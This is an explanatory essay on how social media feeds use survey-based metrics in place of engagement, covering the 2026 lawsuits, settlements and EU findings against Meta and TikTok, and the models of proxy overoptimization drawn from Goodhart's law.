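Facebook's first surveys asked about people as well as posts. Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019), in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, explain that the company asked users to list their closest friends, then looked for patterns, such as being tagged in the same photographs or checking in at the same places, that it could use to guess everyone else's close friends. Facebook first applied its "worth your time" predictions to links, then extended them to photographs and videos in August. In July 2020 it added predictions of what people would not want to see.

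In a 15-day test that year, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This is good evidence that the survey answers contained information that engagement data lacked, at least for political content.

In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta (2021) announced survey questions about whether a post was inspirational and whether people wanted to see more or fewer posts on a topic. She argued that surveys give a more complete picture than engagement because people mostly answer them when they aren't reacting to a post.

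In October 2022 Facebook put "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on some posts. Pressing "Show more" temporarily raises the ranking score of that post and others like it, according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). The buttons work partly as a survey, because Facebook also uses the answers to predict what other people would press.

That prediction is difficult. Someone who presses "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars. Meta also had a few orders of magnitude less data on button presses than on likes (Meta, 2022). The engineers therefore trained the model first to predict likes and shares, then adjusted it using the button presses. They left out people who pressed neither button, because counting silence as a "no" would have pushed the model's predictions close to zero for most users.

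Training a model on likes first makes good use of scarce survey answers, but the model then starts with the assumptions that those answers are meant to correct. Meta had found that some users like a post and then ask to see less of the same, perhaps because they have seen enough.

### Two survey models at Meta

Facebook's Reels model, which Meta described in January 2026, predicts how viewers would answer the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Each day Meta asks it in a random share of viewing sessions and turns the five possible answers into a yes or no. The predicted answer gives a video a modest boost or a demotion in the final ranking formula and also helps choose candidates at an earlier stage.

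The model replaced a rule of thumb for guessing people's interests. According to the surveys, 48.3% of the videos that the old rule identified as matches really were, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The model also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%.

Meta tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%. People may have engaged more because the videos suited them better, or the model's engagement inputs may have steered it towards engaging videos. The published results don't show which explanation is correct, and they omit the length of the test.

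Other Meta researchers doubted that such questions were the right ones. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proposed asking people whether they expected to come back to the platform for more posts of the kind they had just seen. They gave this question and two existing ones to separate groups in 18 countries and collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers per question. They then tested whether adding the answers to what they already knew about the users helped predict who would come back the next day.

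| Answer added to the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the new question made a significant difference. This doesn't contradict Meta's report that the Reels model improved retention. A ranking that applies thousands of opinions about individual videos could raise retention slightly, even if a single opinion predicts little about whether a person returns the next day.

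But the new question changes the survey's purpose by asking people to predict whether they will return, which is what the company's retention metric measures. Someone who opens the app every night despite resolving not to could truthfully answer "very likely". Asking whether a video was worth their time at least lets that person say it wasn't.

The researchers built a ranking rule from predicted answers. A video whose predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76 gets a fixed bonus, and one below 0.38 loses more points the further it falls short. Videos in between keep their score. They set the lower threshold so that about 60% of demotions would be right.

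In a 14-day test, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6 percentage points and reports of content by 1.36. Sessions per user rose by 0.030, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the effect on retention was barely distinguishable from zero. Bakhshi and colleagues say that next-day returns and a two-week test do not show long-term value to users.

### Kuaishou's questionnaire system

Survey answers are rare, so they tend to have little effect on a network that also trains on watch time. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and accepts "uncertain" as an answer. The question appears only after someone has watched for 7 seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who abandon a video at once are not asked about it.

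The main network learns from behaviour as before. Engineers attach a small set of extra parameters to it using LoRA, a common technique for adapting language models. These parameters feed a separate branch that learns only from the questionnaire. The software prevents the questionnaire answers from changing the main network and the behaviour data from changing the extra parameters, but the main network can still use what the extra parameters have learned.

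A further training step pulls the main ranking towards the questionnaire branch. It takes pairs of videos, one with a better answer than the other, and minimizes:

loss = −log σ(0.1 × (M − S))

M is the main network's log score for the better-rated video minus its log score for the other. S is the same difference in the questionnaire branch, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as M grows, and training pushes M up more strongly when M is below S. The formula adapts direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices. After training, only the main network ranks videos, so the survey has no separate weight that engineers could adjust.

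Kuaishou compared the system with its existing ranking for seven days, in two parts of its service.

| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction and viewing time both rose in Kuaishou's test, so the test does not show whether the company would adopt a change that raised satisfaction but reduced viewing time.

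To validate the questionnaire, Li and colleagues checked that people who answered "satisfied" also watched and interacted more than usual. This is some evidence that the answers are valid, but if they agreed perfectly with behaviour, there would be no reason to collect them.

### Approval across divided groups

Another change to ranking metrics favors posts that people on both political sides like. Suppose post A gets 90 likes from one side and 10 from the other, while post B gets 40 from each. Post A ranks higher on total likes, by 100 to 80, but if the platform multiplies the two sides' likes, post B ranks higher, by 1,600 to 900. Real systems use more elaborate formulas, but they also reward approval from both sides.

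A 2020 Facebook study of comments found that material with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality, with more helpful, respectful language and less engagement with bullying. Twitter used the idea to select user-written notes correcting misleading tweets. Its researchers found in 2022 that notes approved by people who usually disagree scored higher for helpfulness and correcting false information.

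Cross-group approval is harder for an organized group to exploit, because the group would need convincing accounts on both sides, but a true statement that one side dislikes scores badly. In the six-month experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, the ranking built on this idea had no significant effect on polarization.

### Controls and "unregretted" time

User controls are another way to collect stated preferences, which the EU wants feeds to rely on more. People rarely use them, but the feedback is informative. At Facebook in 2022, negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. When the company used feedback such as the X in the corner of a post to predict dislikes, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find and prompting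 people to use them. Facebook also added a "Not Interested" option to Reels in October 2025, alongside a new recommendation algorithm, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

Unlike surveys, report and block controls are available to anyone at any time, so some people use them to harm rivals. Platforms respond by capping the effect of these signals or by giving users trust scores.

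It is also hard to decide how far a stated preference should override behaviour. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily newsletter the team built, whose subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics. The system ranks articles once by topic and once by past clicks, then merges the two lists. The team found few standard accuracy tests that check whether a recommender respects what people asked for. They still rely largely on reading the recommendations and judging them by taste.

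X has tried prompts and sliders. In one version, users tell Grok what they want and get an adjustable percentage for each topic. *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Nikita Bier doubted that people could express their preferences through such toggles.

According to Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app*, X's owner, Elon Musk, wrote in January 2025 that the goal was "to maximize unregretted user-seconds", which sounds close to satisfaction. He added that negativity increased the time people spent but not the time they didn't regret. Measuring regret would require asking people or finding a good substitute. The signal weights X published in August 2026 apply to actions and viewing time, and penalties such as the one for "not interested" come closest to a measure of regret.

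By Mick's reading of the December code, that penalty is slightly weaker relative to a like than it was in August, with a predicted "not interested" cancelling about 79 predicted likes, compared with 86 under the August weights. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that Musk said in October that X was working on better predictions of two measures of behaviour, viewing time and completed reading.

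### Whether a survey proxy is harder to game

A predicted survey answer is still an indirect proxy for how much someone valued a video, because it estimates what that person would say if asked. This raises the question of why ranking by it should work better than ranking by clicks or watch time did.

Defenders reply that nobody can volunteer for a random survey. If 1,000 accounts agree to promote a video, they can give it 1,000 likes, but at Kuaishou's survey rate only about five of them would see the survey.

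Low response rates weaken this protection. Those five accounts would all answer, while fewer than 2% of ordinary viewers do, so the campaign would supply as many answers as 50,000 ordinary views. TikTok's weighting would help by giving less weight to people who answer eagerly, and a model that pools answers from many videos would limit the damage any one campaign could do.

Random sampling also protects only the survey answers, not the predictions that creators compete to raise. Gupta's example of an inspirational post was a quote about community that leads someone to volunteer. If a model predicted good answers for such quotes, pages could mass-produce them without inspiring anyone. Ratings would then fall in new surveys, and the platform could retrain the model. Creators can adapt again, but each time they have to find something that people will rate well when asked, which is harder than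 getting a click.

Creators might be able to raise their predicted survey scores without serving viewers better, since viewers gave high ratings to videos that misinformed them. The live tests at Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou changed the ranking for only some users, so they show little about how creators would respond if a survey model helped rank everyone's feed.

### From better ratings to better lives

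Higher ratings for individual videos have seldom measurably changed how people feel overall. In a 2018 holdout test, Facebook's switch to ranking by meaningful social interactions raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. When the company surveyed 100,000 people and compared them with a six-month holdout, it found no difference in general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes usually move wellbeing, polarization and similar measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

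Detecting effects that small requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a platform needs answers from about 6,300 people in each group. For 0.01, it needs about 157,000. A platform that finds no difference may therefore have missed a small benefit or harm.

Narrower experiences are easier to change than general wellbeing. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found it quite difficult to raise general wellbeing. A platform can also focus on the most affected users instead of the average user. One published YouTube method is meant to reduce the "unhealthy" content shown to the 5% of users who see the most of it.

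## Internal documents, verdicts and regulators' demands, 2021 to 2026

Companies' own surveys and tests have also been used as evidence against them. Since Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook's internal documents in 2021, leaks and lawsuits have revealed more of what Meta, TikTok and YouTube knew about users' habits, time spent and bad experiences. Much of this material came out as short extracts in court filings, chosen by the lawyers suing the companies. An extract can show that a company measured something, but it usually omits how the company measured it and whether other studies had different results.

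### TikTok's habit estimate and time-limit test

Fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024. The Kentucky attorney general's office redacted the internal material in its complaint so poorly that Kentucky Public Radio could recover the text, and NPR reported the contents that month.

According to Kentucky's complaint, TikTok had determined that a user forms a habit after 260 videos. The state's lawyers calculated that a person could watch 260 eight-second videos in under 35 minutes, and concluded that an average user was likely to become addicted in that time. At 15 seconds a video, it would take 65 minutes. More importantly, a habit is not an addiction, and the figure alone doesn't show that watching the videos caused the habit. Companies look for such thresholds to learn when new users start returning regularly, and people who enjoy an app from the beginning will both watch more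 and return more.

TikTok's test of its time-limit tool is better evidence. By default, the tool prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of daily use. Their average daily use fell by 1.4% in the test, from about 108.5 minutes to 107. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, limits that people set for themselves, and mostly could not override immediately, cut use by 16%.

The complaint quotes a project manager as writing that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent". It also alleges that TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. By that measure, the tool could succeed even if it barely changed anyone's behaviour. TikTok replied that Kentucky had picked misleading quotes and taken outdated documents out of context. This is a reasonable objection to one manager's remark, but a weaker one to a test result.

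According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg and cited in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

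Nobody can tell whether these changes would have protected him, and a control group is the best way to find out whether a safety change works. But TikTok withheld the changes from a tenth of its users, which is many millions of people, when about 157,000 in each group would have been enough to detect even a very small average change in wellbeing.

### What Meta's surveys counted

About one in eight Facebook users told the company that compulsive use was affecting their sleep, work, parenting or relationships, according to internal research that The Wall Street Journal described in November 2021. In 2019, Facebook's researchers had used a stricter definition and published a much lower figure, 3.1% of American users. In that study, people who considered their use a problem spent more time on Facebook than other users but a smaller proportion of it browsing News Feed, so ranking may be only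 part of the cause.

In another survey, conducted in 2021, Instagram asked users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% reported unwanted sexual advances. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to advise Instagram on wellbeing, sent the results to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives that October and told a Senate committee about them in 2023.

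The states that sued Meta that year contrasted this survey with Meta's public reports. Meta had reported that bullying and harassment made up 0.05 to 0.06% of views on Instagram, while about 28% of the users surveyed had witnessed bullying within a week. The two figures can both be right. If 0.055% of posts contain bullying and someone sees 600 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one such post is:

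1 − (1 − 0.00055)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 28%

This assumes that bullying is spread evenly across feeds and that the survey and Meta's reports define it the same way. Meta's figure measures how common bullying is per post, but a parent wants to know how much of it a child sees in an average week. A company that tracks only the rate per post can report success while a large share of its users have a bad experience.

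School districts suing the platforms described another study in a brief that became public in November 2025. Reuters reported that in 2020 Meta had worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs say Meta buried evidence of harm, and Meta says the study's method was flawed. The result is plausible because published experiments of this kind have found small improvements in wellbeing, but the reports on the brief don't give the size of the effect.

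Lawyers also asked about time-spent goals. Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in February 2026 that Meta had once set such goals but had moved away from them. Reuters reported that the plaintiff's lawyer showed the jury a document listing "milestones" for Instagram, from 40 minutes a day per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Cristos Goodrow gave a similar denial for YouTube. The denials and milestones don't show how much weight either company's ranking gives to predicted viewing time.

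Béjar testified again in August 2026, in the states' trial against Meta in Oakland, California. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he described a company focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even if this harmed their mental wellbeing. Béjar had left Meta in 2021, so he had no inside knowledge of its later work. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended the company's safety record at the same trial, but the case settled before a jury could weigh the two accounts.

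### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

The Los Angeles cases are *bellwethers*, test cases that help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that more than 3,000 claims are pending in California's courts and that federal courts have combined more than 3,000 others. States have also brought cases.

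| Date in 2026 | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico against Meta | Jury sets $375 million in civil penalties |
| 25 March | K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury awards $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages |
| 9 June | The same | Judge refuses to overturn the verdict or order a new trial |
| July | The same | Meta appeals, then YouTube |
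| July | Second Los Angeles test case | TikTok, YouTube and Snap settle; the plaintiff drops the claim against Meta |
| 6 August | New Mexico against Meta, second phase | Judge orders $567 million and new safety measures |
| 26 August | 47 states against Meta | Meta settles for up to $17.1 billion |
| 25 September | Alabama against TikTok | TikTok settles for at least $100 million |
| 30 October to 2 November | Next Los Angeles trial, with two teenage plaintiffs | Meta, then Snap, settle; TikTok and YouTube had done so weeks earlier |

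The New Mexico jury found thousands of violations, each counted separately towards the penalty, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta disputes that verdict too and has said it will appeal the August order.

Meta's settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories is worth up to about $17 billion, or about 8.5% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. About $12 billion is guaranteed. The remaining $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If they do, Meta must also lengthen its night-time block and tighten its daily limit. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

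Three states did not join the settlement. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, Florida is still suing, and New Mexico already had its verdict. By November, New Mexico had also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate data privacy case, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026).

### Whether a verdict shows causation

The Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., who said she had become addicted as a child. A substantial factor need not be the only cause. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app," as quoted in ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

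A jury decides whether an app harmed one person, whereas an experiment measures the app's average effect across a group. Suppose that 10 of every 100 teenagers would become depressed without an app, and 15 would with it. The app then accounts for five of the 15 cases, but the averages don't show which five. A jury can consider one teenager's history, which the averages leave out, but the jury cannot observe how she would have fared without the app. Its verdict is therefore weak evidence about teenagers in general. A small average effect in an experiment also doesn't prove that the jury was wrong about her.

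In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid went further and found that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing factor in the state's youth mental health crisis. The experiments on compulsive use can't confirm or refute this claim about a whole population, because they followed adults for weeks rather than children for years.

Linking harm to a single feature is harder still. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, said in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) that the evidence for each design feature will be weaker than the evidence for the combination. If she is right, a court that considers autoplay alone may find little evidence of harm, even when autoplay, endless scrolling and personalized ranking together do considerable harm.

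The settlements have not resolved this dispute. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences on causation but are settling even cases they might win, because a jury could award a huge sum. Test cases are supposed to work like a sample, as another law professor, Eric Goldman, pointed out, and a defendant that settles one removes data from that sample. By early November 2026 the Los Angeles cases had produced only one verdict, and it was under appeal.

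### Separating design from content

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The defendants objected repeatedly when the questions came close to content.

The distinction works well for some features. A notification at 2 a.m. can wake a child whatever it says, and a court can order a company to stop sending it without judging anyone's speech. The distinction works less well for ranking, because the harm from an endless feed depends partly on which videos the system selects, and selecting videos is close to what a newspaper editor does. But a formula that rewards viewing time does so whatever a video expresses, so a plaintiff could object to the formula without objecting to any particular video.

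Biedscheid did not order Meta to change its ranking. According to Huamani and Schuettler, he reasoned that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations are common across the industry, so restricting only Meta's use of them would put it at a competitive disadvantage. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) adds that he thought an order to change the algorithms could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment.

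A settlement can include terms that a court might not order. Keller, a specialist in internet law, argues that such deals let governments obtain results that would be unconstitutional if a law required them, and that the affected users get no chance to object. She also knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. Her objection is serious, but the payment addresses the problem Biedscheid identified, which is that a platform may lose teenagers to another app if it alone limits their time.

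### What the American remedies change

The table compares the main terms for users under 18. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, gives Meta's limits, and Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*, gives TikTok's. A dash means the reports mention no such term.

| | New Mexico's order to Meta | Meta and 47 states | TikTok and Alabama |
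|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day by default; only a parent can change it | 2 hours a day |
| Night | – | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Notifications | – | None during school hours | – |
| Prompts to pause | – | Yes | After 15, 60 and 90 minutes |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default | – |
| Ranking | No change | Optional chronological feed | Optional non-personalized feed |

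New Mexico's limit works out at about three hours a day. The teenagers in TikTok's own test averaged 108.5 minutes, less than both that limit and the two-hour one, so the limits would mainly affect people who use an app more than average. That may be the right group to target, since self-control problems are concentrated in a minority. A limit that only a parent can change should also do more than a prompt that a teenager can dismiss.

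The settlement's only change to ranking is an optional chronological feed, which teenagers have to find and switch on themselves. Few people switch on optional settings, as Meta found with hidden like counts, which the settlement now makes the default. If many teenagers did switch to the chronological feed, they would probably spend less time on the apps, as adults did in the 2020 election experiment. The reported terms don't change what Meta's ranking optimizes for those who stay on the normal feed.

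Critics made this point as soon as Meta settled. Meetali Jain, head of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the terms rely on parental controls instead of addressing "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving". Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance was more positive, saying that young people had for years demanded protections such as the option to turn off algorithmic feeds. Béjar called the settlement a milestone that addresses very significant problems without solving them.

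An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents and can report concerns to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness, but it need not follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen, who investigated the Kosovo and Macedonia pages while at Facebook and later co-founded the Integrity Institute, welcomed the audit but noted that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, the public may never learn whether the limits reduced anyone's use, and will still depend on leaks and lawsuits for such figures.

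To apply the age limits, Meta must also be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy within a year. Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) objects to building such age checks into the service and argues that the deal is bad for all users.

### The European Commission's findings against TikTok

The European Commission has gone further than the American courts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, so the Commission does not have to show that a feature injured a particular person. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the act, citing features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations.

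On 6 November the Commission issued preliminary findings about the ranking itself. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, described a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. The press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), describes a gap between a proxy and a goal: when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system treats this as "positive signs of interest".

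Officials told Martin that, as far as they knew, this was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. They had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, which may be harmless alone but damaging in a long series. The Commission avoids much of the American dispute because it isn't asking TikTok to remove any video, but part of the dispute remains because somebody still has to decide which subjects become harmful through repetition.

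Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. They concluded that TikTok's methods for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues had found much the same about the button using their own test accounts. The Commission keeps its detailed methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests. Facebook gave a similar reason for not publishing the size of its demotions. Outside researchers can't yet check the Commission's evidence, although TikTok can examine it.

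TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok can challenge the findings before the Commission makes a final decision. If that decision goes against TikTok, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its annual revenue.

### A regulator's ranking metric

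The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach. In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The act needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

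The word "solely" could make that rule very weak. Suppose a girl has told TikTok that she wants more cooking videos and fewer diet videos. The system expects her to watch a diet video for 40 seconds, with a 4% chance of a like, and a cooking video for 20 seconds, with a 5% chance. With invented weights, the score is:

score = seconds watched + 240 × chance of a like + w × stated preference

Her stated preference is +1 for cooking and −1 for diet.

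| Rule | Diet video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only (w = 0) | 49.6 | 32.0 |
| Small weight on her preference (w = 1) | 48.6 | 33.0 |
| Larger weight on her preference (w = 10) | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| Likes only, without viewing time | 9.6 | 12.0 |

The second rule uses more than engagement, but it still ranks the diet video first. Her preference changes the order only when w is above 8.8. A regulator who wants a different feed therefore has to examine the size of the weights or the feed itself, not just the list of signals.

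Removing viewing time from the score also puts the cooking video first in this example, but only because she is slightly more likely to like it. If she often likes diet videos and has an 8% chance of liking this one, the diet video scores 19.2 and ranks first again. The Commission's description of the problem includes likes as well as watching.

Explicit preferences also have limits. Few people use the controls that express them, so TikTok would have to predict most preferences from behaviour, using the old signals again. And a teenager who feels low may ask for sad videos. No published experiment has tested the Commission's proposal on TikTok's young users.

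## Whether the gap widens as ranking gets stronger

Critics of engagement ranking often assume that the harder a platform optimizes for engagement, the further its feed moves from what users value. This could mean that engagement rises more than value does, and that the gap between them keeps growing. It could also mean that each further gain in engagement brings less value than the one before, or that stronger optimization leaves users with less value than weaker optimization would.

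In the invented figures below, a system raises engagement in three equal steps. The gap grows in every column, but users would be better off with a weaker ranking only in the last column.

| Gain in engagement | Value, steady returns | Value, diminishing returns | Value, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 30 | 15 | 9 | 4 |

### Value plus noise

The gap can grow without harming anyone. Suppose a post's engagement is its value to the viewer plus independent noise, which stands for whatever attracts clicks without helping the viewer. Suppose also that value and noise each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most engaging post will then usually have both above-average value and above-average noise.

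*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the scores used in training language models, gives the formula for how much of a high score is real:

expected value = average value + (score − average score) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here the two variances are equal, so half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average is value.

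| Posts to choose from | Engagement of the top post | Its value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Choosing from 10,000 posts instead of 100 widens the gap by half, but it also raises the value of the chosen post by almost one standard deviation. Returns don't diminish, because each additional point of engagement still adds half a point of value.

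Better prediction has the same effect if the predictions capture value and noise equally well. When predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with actual engagement, the top-ranked post out of 100 has engagement of 1.8 and value of 0.9. Perfect predictions double both figures.

Raising the weight on engagement can lower the value of the top post. Suppose the platform also has a survey score for each post, as noisy as engagement but with independent errors. Ranking 100 posts by the sum of the two scores gives a top post with engagement of 3.1 and value of 2.0. If the platform puts all the weight on engagement, engagement rises to 3.5 and value falls to 1.8, because the ranking no longer uses the survey. A larger pool, a better model and a higher weight all make optimization stronger, but only the higher weight reduces value in this example.

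### When a few posts have enormous scores

Bell curves rarely produce extreme values. Suppose instead that engagement equals value, except that one post in 1,000 gets 10 extra points of engagement for a reason unrelated to its value, such as a quarrel in the comments. The table gives averages.

| Posts to choose from | Engagement of the top post | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
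| 10,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

With 100 posts, there is usually no quarrel, and the most valuable post ranks first. With 1,000 posts, there is probably one quarrel, and it ranks first regardless of its value. Engagement more than doubles, while value falls by more than a third. With 10,000 posts, the system can choose the best of about ten quarrels, so value begins to recover.

That recovery depends on every quarrel adding the same 10 points. If some added 100 or 1,000, the biggest quarrel would win instead. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when noise is heavy-tailed, independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, raising the score needed for selection eventually returns the expected value of the selected items to the average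 of all items, no better than a random draw. With light-tailed noise and no upper limit on value, expected value keeps rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined what happens between those limits for a goal that can only lie between 0 and 1. With exponential noise, the goal rises and then levels off as selection gets stricter. With noise that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the goal rises and then drops sharply to the average it would have without selection. By their rough rule for the power-law case, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe for picking the top half of the candidates, but not a much smaller share. Picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. YouTube's 2016 candidate network was much stricter than that, keeping a few hundred videos out of a million.

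A high correlation across all posts is therefore weak evidence about the few that reach the top of a feed. Independent noise can make the selection useless, but it can't make the chosen posts worse than random ones. They can be worse only if engagement is highest for things people dislike, as Mark Zuckerberg said of posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the noise has the heaviest tail where the goal is lowest, so optimizing the metric drives the goal down without limit.

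Whether a real feed's scores have heavy tails depends on its design. Facebook's scores in 2019 almost certainly did, since the average post scored a few hundred and a few posts scored a billion. Posts surely do not differ that much in value. However, a formula that adds up the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions has an upper limit, because no probability can exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the collapse they describe.

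Popularity can also create extreme scores by reinforcing itself. Lerman recounts the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs got most of the downloads, but different songs became popular in identical settings. Ratings of the songs' quality by a separate group, who judged them without the ranking, poorly predicted which ones succeeded.

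### When engagement uses up something else

Besides noise, limits on a feed's space and a person's attention can also cause a loss of value, because more of one thing can mean less of another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a feed with four attributes that its designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four amounts. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents the limits on space and attention.

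The designers can measure revenue and engagement quality more easily than wellbeing, so the system maximizes those two. The table follows this example from an invented starting point, with equal amounts of the two measured attributes and equal amounts of the two omitted ones.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and wellbeing | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
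| Moderate optimization | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Strong optimization | 13.0 | 5.6 | 18.6 |
| Maximum | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Total utility rises at first, because the feed starts with little revenue or engagement and plenty of everything else. Returns then diminish, and total utility falls after the second row, so a company that stopped measuring there would conclude that its metric worked. The last 1.1-point gain in the proxy comes with a loss of 5.6 points of diversity and wellbeing.

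Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves out something people care about will eventually make them worse off than they were at the start. The conditions are roughly that further gains in an attribute become less worthwhile relative to the sacrifices they require, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to matter. The second condition is easier to doubt, because if the worst a ranking can do to diversity is make the feed slightly dull, the loss may never outweigh the gains.

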